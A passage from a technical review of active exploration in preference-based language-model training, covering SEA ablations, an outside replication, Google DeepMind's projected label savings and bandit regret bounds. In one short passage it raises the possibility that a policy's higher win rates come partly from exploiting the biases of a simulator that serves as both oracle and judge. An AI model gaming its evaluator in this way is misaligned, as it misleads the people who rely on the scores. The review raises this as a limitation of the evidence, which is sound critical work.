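Liu and colleagues compared seven variants of SEA to find out which parts help, using the 1-billion-parameter model and DPO. Some variants answer test prompts directly with the policy, while others use best-of-N sampling, in which the ensemble selects the answer.

| Variant | Test answers | Pairs | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Passive online DPO | Policy | Random | Policy |
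| 2. SEA without synthetic labels | Policy | Active | Policy and ensemble |
| 3. SEA | Policy | Active | Policy and ensemble, with synthetic labels for the policy |
| 4. Passive with an ensemble | Best of N from the policy | Random | Policy and ensemble |
| 5. Active without synthetic labels | Best of N from the policy | Active | Policy and ensemble |
| 6. SEA with best-of-N sampling | Best of N from the policy | Active | Policy and ensemble, with synthetic labels for the policy |
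| 7. Frozen-model method | Best of N from the reference model | Active | Ensemble |

Active pair choice helped on its own. Variant 2 did better than variant 1, and variant 5 did better than variant 4. The second comparison is especially useful because both variants use an ensemble to select the final answer, a control that the frozen-model experiment lacked.

Synthetic labels improved results further, as variant 3 did better than variant 2 and variant 6 did better than variant 5. This gain comes from extra training on labels that require no extra annotation, not from exploration. Variant 7 stopped improving once its ensemble had converged, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the limits of its fixed policy.

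The reported saving of 2 to 5 times is for the full method, so it includes the effects of both pair choice and synthetic labels. For every 100 oracle labels after the first 1,000, SEA trains the policy on about 43 synthetic ones. If these were as useful as oracle labels, they would account for a factor of 1.43 in the saving, leaving a factor of 1.4 to 3.5 for pair choice. This calculation is rough because synthetic labels contain more errors than the oracle's but may also lead the policy to write better candidates.

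The ablation has no variant that combines random pairs with synthetic labels. If synthetic labels helped passive training as much as they helped SEA, a comparison in which both used them would show a smaller saving.

It also doesn't isolate the value of the uncertainty estimate. SEA's first response is the one that some ensemble member scores highest out of 20 candidates, so it usually scores well, while passive training compares two ordinary samples. A rule that ignored uncertainty and paired the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest might give some of the same benefit, as similar rules did for Melikidze and colleagues.

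### Three selection rules and two goals

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the best rule depends on the goal. For a chatbot that learns from its users, they measured the average win rate of the responses compared during training. For paid annotation, they measured the win rate of the latest policy on held-out prompts. The table ranks the three rules on each measure.

| Selection rule | Responses compared during training | Policy on held-out prompts |
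|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Best | Third |
| SEA's rule for paid annotation | Second | Best |
| Largest disagreement about the score difference | Third | Second |

Double Thompson sampling chose the best responses during training but improved the policy most slowly. The rule that selected only for disagreement chose the worst responses but improved the policy faster. SEA's annotation rule, which first chooses a promising response and then selects for disagreement, produced the best policy.

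In the frozen-model experiment, infomax did much worse than double Thompson sampling. The order is reversed here, probably because the labels are used to train different things. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained only a reward model, which had to identify the best of 100 responses, so it helped to compare strong candidates with each other. In SEA, the labelled pairs also train the policy directly. Liu and colleagues point out that double Thompson sampling picks two responses of similarly high quality, and that such pairs produce smaller gradients. Melikidze and colleagues found the same problem in 2026.

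The disagreement rule also differs slightly from infomax because it uses the variance of the score difference instead of the variance of the win probability. In the earlier four-candidate example, the three ensemble members put A ahead of D by 4.0, 0.5 and 3.0 points, a variance of 3.25. For A and B, the differences are 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5, a variance of 1.33. The disagreement rule ranks A and D above A and B, while infomax reverses that order. The disagreement rule favours pairs with a wide score gap, even when the likely winner is fairly clear, and DPO can learn from that contrast.

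Asghari and colleagues also selected pairs by ensemble disagreement in their 2026 experiments. The SEA results suggest that this is a sensible choice when the policy learns, but that starting from a promising response might work better. That ranking may not carry over, because Asghari and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

### A second judge and a narrow test

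The Skywork oracle always picks the response with the higher score, whereas people often disagree about close comparisons. For a noisier test, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The learning curves became more variable, and the ranking of APL and XPO reversed. APL learned quickly at first, but passive training overtook it. XPO was unstable early on but finished above passive training. SEA again learned fastest and had the best final policy.

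The ranking of APL and XPO depends on the judge, so a small difference between methods under one judge is weak evidence that either is better in general. SEA's lead is more convincing because it held under both judges. GPT-4o-mini is still a model, though, and its errors may not resemble the disagreements among human annotators.

A deterministic oracle may also favour rules that select uncertain pairs. Suppose two responses are almost equally good. Skywork gives the same answer every time, so one label settles how it ranks them. Human annotators might split 55 to 45, so a single label would be weak evidence of which response most people prefer. The main results could overstate how many labels SEA would save with human annotators.

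The experiments covered only summarization and used Pythia models, which date from 2023. Short summaries of Reddit posts may be easier for a small ensemble to judge than answers to a wide range of questions. These limits matter more for the size of the saving than for the ablation, which tested every variant on the same task.

### A later test on newer models

Liu and colleagues released their training software, oat, in October 2024, with SEA, APL and XPO included. The project page for *OAT* (Liu, Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) lists four updates in 2025, all about reinforcement learning. One added support for mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Because that check is automatic and free, there is much less reason to try to use fewer labels.

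Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), an outside group, have since tested SEA on general instructions in *AERO*, adapting its oat version as a baseline for their own method. They used prompts from UltraFeedback and kept Skywork as the oracle. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval at the end of training, with the number of oracle labels in brackets. The ± values are standard errors over three seeds, and scores without one come from single runs.

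| Model | Before training | Passive online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1 | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 ± 0.5 (45,300) | 11.7 ± 0.4 (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1 | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 ± 0.2 (45,300) | 15.3 ± 0.4 (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7 | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

SEA scored higher than passive training on all three models with about 30% fewer oracle labels. Singhal and colleagues had no obvious reason to exaggerate its performance, since it was a competitor to the method they were proposing. The AlpacaEval judge, a GPT-4 model, also had no part in the training.

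Intermediate scores give a rough idea of the label-efficiency ratio. With Llama-3-8B, SEA matched passive training's final score at 9,300 labels, while passive training was below that score at 25,600. If the curves rise steadily, the ratio at that score is at least 2.8. With Qwen, the same reasoning gives a range of 1.4 to 6.9. Both results are compatible with the original claim, but single runs can be misleading. For example, passive training of Llama-3.2-1B scored 10.2 at 38,400 labels and 8.8 at 64,000.

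SEA did less well on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. With a correction for length and formatting, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.0 before training, 17.7 after passive training and 15.8 after SEA. The confidence intervals overlap, so these scores don't show that SEA made the model worse, but the gain on AlpacaEval may not reflect a general improvement.

SEA also needs more computation. With Llama-3.2-1B, a run took about 28 hours on two A100 GPUs, compared with 11 hours for passive training. Most of the extra work comes from generating 20 responses to each prompt, instead of two, and scoring them with the ensemble.

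### How far synthetic labels can replace the oracle

SEA decides at random which pairs get a synthetic label. AERO instead sends a prompt to the oracle when the ensemble disagrees about the best response. Each of 20 ensemble members votes for one of the 20 candidates, and the program measures how widely the votes are spread:

$$\mathrm{VE}(x)=-\sum_{j=1}^{20}p_j\log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of members that vote for response $j$. A unanimous vote gives zero, and an even split between two responses gives 0.69. In each batch, the program sets a threshold that best separates the high values from the low ones. The oracle labels a pair for each prompt above the threshold. For the other prompts, the ensemble labels the pair whose winner it predicts most confidently.

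Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of these synthetic labels against the oracle, and only 76.4% agreed, even though AERO had selected cases in which the ensemble was relatively confident. SEA takes each synthetic label from one random ensemble member, so its labels may be less accurate. When Singhal and colleagues tried single-member labels in AERO, the win rate was lower for most of the second half of training.

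They also trained Llama-3.2-1B with different shares of prompts sent to the oracle. The table shows win rates against the starting model after 500 updates, as judged by the training oracle. Results for each fixed share come from one seed, while those for AERO's usual setting are given as the range over three seeds.

| Share sent to the oracle | Oracle labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2 |
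| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6 |
| About 46%, AERO's usual setting | 26,900–27,600 | 63.8–64.6 |
| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8 |

Reducing the share from 65% to 15% saved almost three quarters of the oracle labels and lowered the win rate by less than a point. One seed per setting is too few to establish the best share, but synthetic labels appear able to replace a large part of the oracle labels. They could therefore also explain a substantial part of the saving in SEA.

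The ensemble's uncertainty was still useful for deciding which prompts needed the oracle. When Singhal and colleagues chose the oracle's prompts at random, keeping AERO's usual share of oracle labels, the average win rate was lower at every label count they compared. Their experiments had no passive arm with synthetic labels, so they don't show how much random pairs would gain from the same extra training.

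## Google DeepMind's 2026 claim of tenfold and thousandfold savings

Liu and colleagues measured SEA's saving relative to passive online training, while Asghari and colleagues compared their method with offline training. In March 2026, they reported that it needed less than a tenth as many labels, and they projected a thousandfold saving at a million labels. As in SEA, the policy learns throughout training, and an ensemble of reward models selects which of its responses the oracle compares. The main difference is that the policy learns by reinforcement learning against a reward model instead of by DPO.

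The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained on about 200,000 prompts. The simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the labels and judged the results. Win rates are relative to the supervised fine-tuned model that training started from.

### Four ways to collect the labels

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods.

| Method | Model that writes the compared responses | Pair the oracle labels |
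|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random |
| Periodic | Policy from the latest retraining, every 400 batches | Random |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of 16 |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Most disputed two of 16 |

The periodic method returns to the starting parameters after every 400 batches and retrains the reward model and the policy on all the labels so far. Shorter periods give better results but require more frequent full retraining. The two online methods avoid full retraining by making a small update after each batch.

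If the periodic method's batches also contain 64 comparisons, it first retrains after 25,600 labels. Until then it is the same as offline training, so it needs at least 25,600 labels to match the win rate that offline training reaches with 200,000. Its saving at that win rate would therefore be less than about eightfold.

"Offline" means something slightly different here than in the DPO experiments. Reinforcement learning normally trains a policy on responses it has just generated, so the offline policy probably learned from fresh responses too, but its reward model was trained only on labels for the starting model's responses. The online methods keep updating the reward model on the policy's new responses.

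### How 64 labels train the policy

One round of the plain online method has five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The program picks two of the 16 at random for each prompt, and the oracle labels the pair.
3. The reward model trains on the 64 labels.
4. The policy trains on two pairs per prompt: the one the oracle labelled, and the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses.
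5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts. It trains on the highest-scoring response paired with the lowest, and the second-highest paired with the second-lowest.

Each round therefore trains the policy on 256 pairs, only 64 of which the oracle has labelled. Even for those 64, the policy trains on the reward model's estimated probability of winning, so the oracle's labels affect the policy only through the reward model. This resembles SEA's synthetic labels, but here the passive online method gets the same extra training as the active one, which removes a difference that made SEA's saving hard to interpret.

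Asghari and colleagues also tried to train the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model. Their best result was somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their online method. One possible reason is that a reward model can score as many unlabelled pairs as the policy can generate, while direct training can use only the labelled pairs.

### The affirmative nudge

The policy update is a variant of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes a sampled response more likely if its reward is high and less likely if it is low. For response $y$ compared with response $y'$, the update is

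$$\Delta\theta=\Big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\,\nabla_\theta D$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that $y$ beats $y'$, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The penalty in the last term keeps the policy's next-token probabilities close to those of an anchor policy, and $D$ estimates the distance between them. The small positive constant $\epsilon$ is the "affirmative nudge".

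The program applies the update to each pair in both orders. Suppose the reward model gives $y$ a 70% chance of winning. Without the nudge, $y$ gets a signal of +0.20 and $y'$ gets −0.20. With an illustrative $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15, so the update pushes the better response up more than it pushes the worse one down. If the reward model rates the responses equally, both get a small push upwards.

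Asghari and colleagues added the nudge because earlier online RLHF algorithms improved for a while and then got sharply worse, which they call "tanking". Two other remedies, keeping a version of the policy from before the decline and lowering the learning rate, gave lower win rates than the nudge.

This small constant matters because the program picks responses with extreme scores for most pairs, instead of sampling them at random from the current policy. Adding the constant to all the signals therefore makes those responses more likely overall. If every response were a random sample, the constant would make no difference on average, because probabilities must sum to one and the upward pushes on different responses would cancel out.

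It may also offset a problem that Tang and colleagues saw with contrastive losses, where the winning responses became less likely during training along with the losing ones. A net upward push would counter this. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take a separate experiment.

### Picking the most disputed pair

The information-directed method follows the same five steps but uses the infomax rule in step 2. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, and the program sends the oracle the pair on which the 100 ensemble members disagree most.

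Each ensemble member adds the outputs of two small networks built on the reward model's main body. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns from the labels. The fixed networks keep the members' predictions different where labels are scarce, as did the penalty that Dwaracherla and colleagues used.

A separate output of the reward model, the point estimate, scores responses during the policy's training. Training the ensemble doesn't change the reward model's main body, so the ensemble can improve the policy only by choosing more useful labels. This makes the design a fairly clean test of exploration.

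Asghari and colleagues show which pairs the rule would choose at the start of training. One prompt asks for the main reason, according to an article, for a 1933 US order against hoarding gold. The pair with the least disagreement consists of two almost identical sentences saying that the order freed the Federal Reserve to increase the money supply. In the pair with the most disagreement, both responses reach the same conclusion, but one supports it with a list of background reasons, while the other quotes the article and explains the rule that tied currency to gold reserves.

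At that point, however, the ensemble hasn't learned anything from the labels. Its members disagree because of their random starting weights, so the variance mostly reflects how differently the reward model represents the two responses. A simpler rule that picked dissimilar responses might choose much the same pairs. The examples therefore show that infomax avoids near-duplicates, but not that its choices reflect what the ensemble has already learned from labels.

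Infomax did much better here than we might expect from the frozen-model experiment. It fell far behind double Thompson sampling in that experiment, perhaps because it used labels on poor responses. Labeling poor responses may be less wasteful here because the policy trains on the lowest-scoring responses as well as the highest, so the reward model needs to score both accurately. Asghari and colleagues didn't test double Thompson sampling, so we can't tell which rule is better in this setting.

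### Splitting the tenfold saving

The information-directed method reached with 20,000 labels a win rate that offline training needed more than 200,000 labels to reach. At 64 labels per batch, that is about 313 batches instead of more than 3,100.

To illustrate the difference, Asghari and colleagues gave both policies a multiple-choice problem about a man who would have walked 20 km further at 14 km/h than at 10 km/h. The offline policy set up the right equations, made an algebra mistake, and answered that none of the options was correct. The other policy calculated that an extra 4 km/h would take five hours to add 20 km, and correctly answered 50 km. One example can't show how often this happens, or that exploration caused the improvement, since the comparison is with offline training.

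The same is true of the tenfold saving, which is the product of an online factor and an exploration factor. To separate them, we need to know how many labels the passive online method takes to reach the same win rate. Asghari and colleagues plot its learning curve, but in their written results they only rank the methods. The passive method did much better than offline training and worse than information-directed exploration, so it needed somewhere between 20,000 and 200,000 labels, which allows many possible splits between the two factors.

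| Labels for passive online training | Online factor | Exploration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 63,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 5 |

These rows are illustrations, not measurements. The order of the curves shows only that each factor is greater than 1 and less than about 10. If exploration saved as much here as SEA did over passive training (2 to 5 times), the online factor would also be between 2 and 5. This is only a rough guide, because SEA used a different model, task and loss, and its saving included the effect of synthetic labels.

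The online factor reflects the nudge and the incremental updates as well as labels on fresh responses. The exploration factor also reflects a larger reward model, because the information-directed method replaces the single linear layer that produces the point estimate with a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. If the larger network learns more from the same labels, some of the apparent gain from exploration comes from architecture. A passive run with the larger network would settle this.

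Another useful control would have the oracle label the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. The program already finds this pair for the policy's training, so the rule would add no computation and wouldn't need an ensemble. Melikidze and colleagues found that training on pairs with a wide quality gap produced good policies without any uncertainty estimate. If this rule matched infomax, there would be little reason to maintain 100 extra reward networks.

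Even so, the result is much more favourable to exploration than Oh and colleagues' test of APL, a rule that uses no ensemble.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

The thousandfold figure is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates of each method and extended both curves far beyond the data. The curves have the form

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. At $n=a$ the win rate is 50%, the same as the starting model's. After that, the shortfall from 100% shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of labels doubles, and a larger $b$ means that it shrinks faster.

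To find how many offline labels match a given number of active ones, we set the two win rates equal:

$$\left(\frac{n_{\text{offline}}}{a_{\text{offline}}}\right)^{b_{\text{offline}}}=\left(\frac{n_{\text{active}}}{a_{\text{active}}}\right)^{b_{\text{active}}}$$

It follows that $n_{\text{offline}}$ is proportional to $n_{\text{active}}$ raised to the power $b_{\text{active}}/b_{\text{offline}}$. The two matches that Asghari and colleagues quote, 20,000 labels with 200,000 and a million with a billion, determine this power:

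$$\frac{b_{\text{active}}}{b_{\text{offline}}}=\frac{\log(10^9/200{,}000)}{\log(10^6/20{,}000)}=\frac{\log 5{,}000}{\log 50}\approx 2.2$$

So the active method's exponent must be about 2.2 times that of offline training. If the exponents were equal, the saving would stay tenfold at any number of labels, so the growth to a thousandfold comes entirely from the difference between them. The projection is very sensitive to this difference. The next table keeps the match at 20,000 labels and changes only the ratio of the exponents.

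| Ratio of exponents | Offline labels matched by 1 million active labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10× |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71× |
| 2.0 | 500 million | 500× |
| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000× |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500× |

If the true ratio were 2.0 instead of 2.18, an error of less than 10%, the projected saving would fall by half. Exponents fitted to noisy win rates could easily be off by that much.

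Suppose, for illustration, that offline training reaches a 65% win rate with 20,000 labels and 75% with 200,000. For the thousandfold projection to hold, the active method would have to go from 75% with 20,000 labels to about 93% with a million. If it fell three percentage points short, at 90%, offline training would need only about 106 million labels to match it, and the saving would be roughly 100-fold.

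The 1,000-fold ratio also makes the improvement sound larger than it would be in use, since nobody is likely to collect a billion comparisons. In the same example, a million labels would give a win rate of 93% with the active method and about 80% with offline training, which would still be a large gain.

The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. This is impossible if the starting model already gives the best answer to some prompts. For example, if the starting model correctly answers "Positive." to a question about sentiment, any policy can at best tie. If this were true of 10% of the prompts and a tie counted as half a win, the win rate could never exceed 95%.

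The projection could be too low or too high if one of the methods stops improving. Offline training might level off first, because its reward model has no labels for the kinds of responses that a much better policy would write. No number of offline labels would then match the active method's performance, and the ratio would be infinite. Or the active method might level off soon after 20,000 labels, for example because a 9-billion-parameter model can't learn much more from the simulator. The saving at a million labels would then be far less than 1,000-fold.

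For the projection to hold, offline training would also have to keep improving up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 in the headline comparison. With the same pool of 200,000 prompts, that would mean 5,000 comparisons per prompt. We can't determine from a fit to the existing data whether the curve would keep its shape over that range. Dwaracherla and colleagues speculated in 2024 that exploration might save several orders of magnitude with enough feedback. The new projection makes that idea more precise but doesn't test it.

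### Human labels and independent tests

The training runs used no human labels. With human annotators, each of the 313 rounds would have to wait for the labels from the previous round. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO can tolerate some delay between refreshes, but the new algorithm would need to be tested separately.

A more serious limitation, as in the frozen-model experiment, is that the same simulator is both oracle and judge, so some of the higher win rate may come from exploiting its biases. The arithmetic answer about the walking man suggests a real improvement, but a second judge, human ratings or standard benchmarks would be much stronger evidence. Such checks matter most for the projection, because win rates close to 100% leave the most room for exploiting the judge.

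The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, similarly describes the gain within the simulator as solid but expresses doubt that the same scaling would hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger starting models.

An outside group would find the experiment hard to repeat because the simulator depends on a proprietary model, and Asghari and colleagues say they did not intend to give enough detail to reproduce the work. No independent replication is widely known as of October 2026. A smaller version with a public reward model could still test the most important claims if it included the two missing controls and scored the policies with a judge not used in training.

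Related methods may be in commercial use. According to Stanford University's *Benjamin Van Roy*, a biography of one of the researchers behind the 2024 frozen-model experiment, Google products use technology from his DeepMind team to adapt language models to human feedback. The biography doesn't identify the algorithm or give any figures, so we can't tell from it whether the tenfold saving holds with human labels.

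Asghari and colleagues' method chooses responses but not prompts, and they expect further gains from choosing both. They also expect gains from modelling uncertainty in more of the reward model than its final layers. They suggest extending the approach to conversations with several turns and to AI agents, where the effects of an action may appear only much later. For responses too complex for people to compare unaided, they propose that an AI system help frame the comparison, for example by giving people a checkable reason to prefer one response.

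## Do the gains match what bandit theory predicts?

Most exploration methods for language models borrow from bandit theory, whose theorems bound how much an algorithm can lose while it learns. These theorems suggest when exploration should help most and when it should be unnecessary, though they don't predict a specific saving in labels, such as twofold or tenfold. We can compare some of their predictions with the experiments.

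### Regret bounds for duels

Wu and Liu proved their bound for double Thompson sampling in a setting with $K$ fixed arms and preferences that don't change over time. If arm $i$ beats arm $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$ and no two arms are exactly tied, the expected regret after $T$ comparisons is at most

$$\log T\sum_{\text{pairs}}\left(\frac{4\alpha}{\Delta_{ij}^2}+\frac{1+\epsilon}{D_{ij}}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{K^2}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

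In each pair, $i$ is the arm that loses more often. $\Delta_{ij}$ is the distance between $p_{ij}$ and one half, and $D_{ij}$ is the KL divergence between a coin with bias $p_{ij}$ and a fair one. The constant $\alpha$ is above 0.5 and sets the width of the confidence bounds, and $\epsilon$ is any positive number. Regret in this theorem depends on the share of rivals that each arm beats, so each comparison adds at most 1 to the regret.

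The sum has one term for each pair of arms, so the bound grows as $K^2\log T$. Wu and Liu reduce it to $K\log T+K^2\log\log T$ for problems in which one arm beats all the others, under a further assumption about ties. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles $\log T$, so the average loss per comparison shrinks towards zero.

Language models don't fit this setting, because a program rarely compares the same response twice. The version of the rule for language models also lacks the confidence bounds that discard weak arms. Wu and Liu show why the bounds matter with an example in which arm 1 beats every other arm 50.1% of the time, and arm 2 always beats every arm except arm 1. Without the bounds, the algorithm may keep choosing arm 2 for a long time. A reward model that uses Bradley-Terry scores can't represent this case. Arm 1 beats arms 2 and 3 equally often, so arms 2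 and 3 would need the same score, and arm 2 couldn't always beat arm 3. Dropping the bounds may therefore do less harm in language models, but the theorem no longer applies.

The contextual dueling bandit is a closer match. In its linear form, every score is a weighted sum of $d$ features, so a label on one prompt also provides evidence about others. Liu and colleagues take their definition of regret from this literature, citing Saha's 2021 work on contextual preference bandits. For this kind of problem, *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024) proves a lower bound on worst-case regret of

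$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{24\sqrt2}$$

With square-root growth, halving the average loss per comparison takes four times as many comparisons. The square-root bound is consistent with the logarithmic bound, which contains $1/\Delta_{ij}^2$ and so becomes very large when two arms are nearly tied. The square-root bound describes the hardest problem for a given $T$, in which the differences between arms are so small that $T$ comparisons can barely detect them.

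### When passive training misses the better response

Xie and colleagues proved that passive online DPO can fail even when there are only two responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a reference model for which, with a fixed positive probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the best KL-regularized reward by at least 1/8. That is only about 6 rounds at $\beta=0.05$, but about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$ and 36 billion at $\beta=0.005$.

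The failure happens because the reference model rarely writes the better response. A policy that always writes one particular response, which has probability $p$ under the reference model, incurs a KL penalty of $\beta\log(1/p)$. When $\beta$ is small, switching to a better response is worthwhile even if it is extremely rare. But passive training has to generate that response by chance before any label can favour it. Online DPO has this problem even though it samples from its current policy throughout, so fresh responses alone don't solve it.

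XPO's guarantee avoids this exponential wait. Ignoring constants, its best policy after $T$ labels falls short of the optimum by at most

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

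- One of those policies is the optimal one.
- No policy changes the log-probability of a response by more than $V_{\max}/\beta$ relative to the reference model.
- $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, the coverability coefficient, is not too large. It is the smallest $C$ for which some distribution over responses gives every response at least $1/C$ of the probability that any policy gives it.

Song and colleagues' coverage constant places the same requirement on the reference model itself. In the two-response example, tossing a fair coin between the responses gives $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\le2$, however rarely the reference model writes the better one. XPO therefore needs a number of labels proportional to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$ to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, with no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a loss that is generally not convex.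 Xie and colleagues expect that minimum to become harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks.

### The range of the rewards

The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is still exponential. Because the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, the bound on the number of labels grows as $e^{4R_{\max}}$. Widening the range of rewards from one point to two multiplies this bound by about 55, before counting the other terms.

The factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model. A response with a 5-point lead wins 99.3% of the time and one with a 6-point lead wins 99.8%, so telling those two leads apart takes hundreds of labels. Xie and colleagues call the exponential dependence intrinsic to the model and say all earlier guarantees share it.

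*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) introduces SE-POPO, which is designed to remove the exponential scaling with R_max. It does this by applying optimism to the probability of winning, which stays between 0 and 1 however wide the range of rewards.

The practical version of SE-POPO also weakens its bonus over three rounds of training, from 0.1 to 0.05 to zero. The XPO baseline's bonus falls from 0.001 to 0.0005 to zero. Switching the bonus off in the last round makes sense because no later round could use the responses it would encourage. The researchers chose these values by their AlpacaEval scores, so AlpacaEval isn't an independent test in that study.

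### Why a strong KL penalty may be enough

Later theorems suggest that deliberate exploration may be unnecessary when the KL penalty is strong. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) showed that the penalty can reduce the number of labels needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ to the order of $1/\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.01, that is 100 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The bound also includes a fixed number of labels that depends on how well the reference model covers the good responses. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proved that an optimistic algorithm has regret of order $\frac1\beta\,d_{\mathcal R}\log(N_{\mathcal R}T)$, where $N_{\mathcal R}$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d_{\mathcal R}$ measures how complex they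 are.

The improvement comes from the regularized objective being curved near its maximum, so a small error in the estimated rewards causes a loss of only about the square of that error. If the error after $t$ labels is about $1/\sqrt t$, the loss is about $1/t$, and adding these losses over 10,000 rounds gives 9.8. Without the regularization penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on one response, and a small error can put that probability on the wrong one. The loss can then be as large as the error itself, and the same sum is about 198.

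Zhao and colleagues still used optimism to get the logarithmic rate. Wu, Yang and colleagues proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (October 2025) that optimism isn't needed to get it. Their algorithm draws one response from the current best-guess policy and the other from the reference model, gets a label, and refits its estimate to all the labels so far. It uses no exploration bonus or uncertainty estimate, so its choice of pairs is essentially passive. The result also covers preferences that no set of scores can describe, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

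The proof relies on a limit to how far the best policy can move. With rewards between 0 and 1, the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by the average of those factors. Both quantities lie between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$, so

$$e^{-1/\beta}\le\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le e^{1/\beta}$$

If the best policy often writes a response, the reference model must write it at least occasionally, and random samples will eventually include it. That can take a very long time, because the regret bound for greedy sampling includes the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. In Xie and colleagues' example, the wait also grows exponentially in $1/\beta$, so the positive and negative results are compatible.

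Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling only in small simulations with six possible actions and $\beta=1$. Greedy sampling learned about as fast as the optimistic algorithms but had slightly higher regret. These simulations are an easy case for it, because the extra factor is only 2.7.

### A response with probability 1 in 10,000

Suppose the reference model writes an excellent response to a prompt once in 10,000 samples, and that response has a reward of 1 while all others have a reward of 0. The exact solution for the best policy shows how much it matters whether training ever finds the excellent response.

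| $\beta$ | Limit on the increase in probability | Probability under the best policy | Regularized reward lost by never finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7× | 0.03% | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 148× | 1.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 22,000× | 69% | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 490 million× | over 99.9% | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | $2.7\times10^{43}$× | over 99.9% | 0.91 |

At $\beta=1$, even the best policy would almost never write the response, so failing to find it loses almost no reward. At $\beta=0.05$, failing to find it loses more than half the available reward. The effect depends on the size of $\beta$ relative to the range of the rewards. If rewards span three points, $\beta=0.1$ allows a response's probability to increase by a factor of up to $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. Language-model training can therefore easily fall in the range where exploration matters in theory.

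A selection rule can choose the excellent response for comparison only if that response is among the candidates. A set of 16 samples includes it about 0.16% of the time, and a set of 100 about 1%. Suppose the program labels one pair for each of 20,000 prompts, and each prompt has an equally rare excellent response.

| Candidates per prompt | Prompts where the excellent response appears |
|---|---|
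| 2 (passive sampling) | 4 |
| 16 | 32 |
| 100 | 199 |

Even a rule that recognized the excellent response every time would include it in at most $N/2$ times as many comparisons as passive sampling, where $N$ is the number of candidates the rule chooses from. That is 8 times as many with 16 candidates and 50 times as many with 100. A real rule will do worse, especially early on, when the ensemble has no labels that would make the response stand out.

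These limits apply to a fixed policy. Training on the few comparisons that include such a response, or adding an optimism bonus, could make similar responses more common.

### Predictions against the experiments

| Prediction | Evidence from language models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Active exploration beats passive sampling | Ensemble-based rules did so for Dwaracherla and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues. APL gave no consistent gain on newer models, and XPO's gains were within the noise. | Confirmed for some rules |
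| The advantage grows with the number of labels | Two Google DeepMind studies suggest growth, but one relies on inconclusive plots and the other on extrapolation. APL's advantage on film reviews shrank. | Unresolved |
| The advantage is largest where good responses are rare | GEB gained 3 to 8 points on difficult mathematics and about 1 to 3 on chat. DEPO gained least on the hardest coding problems. | Partly supported |
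| The best rule depends on the goal | Different rules gave the best responses during training and the best final policy for Liu and colleagues. | Confirmed in one study |
| Strong regularization makes exploration unnecessary | The evidence comes from simulations with six actions. | Untested |
| Passive online DPO can miss a better response for exponentially long | Standard tests can't detect this failure. | Untested |
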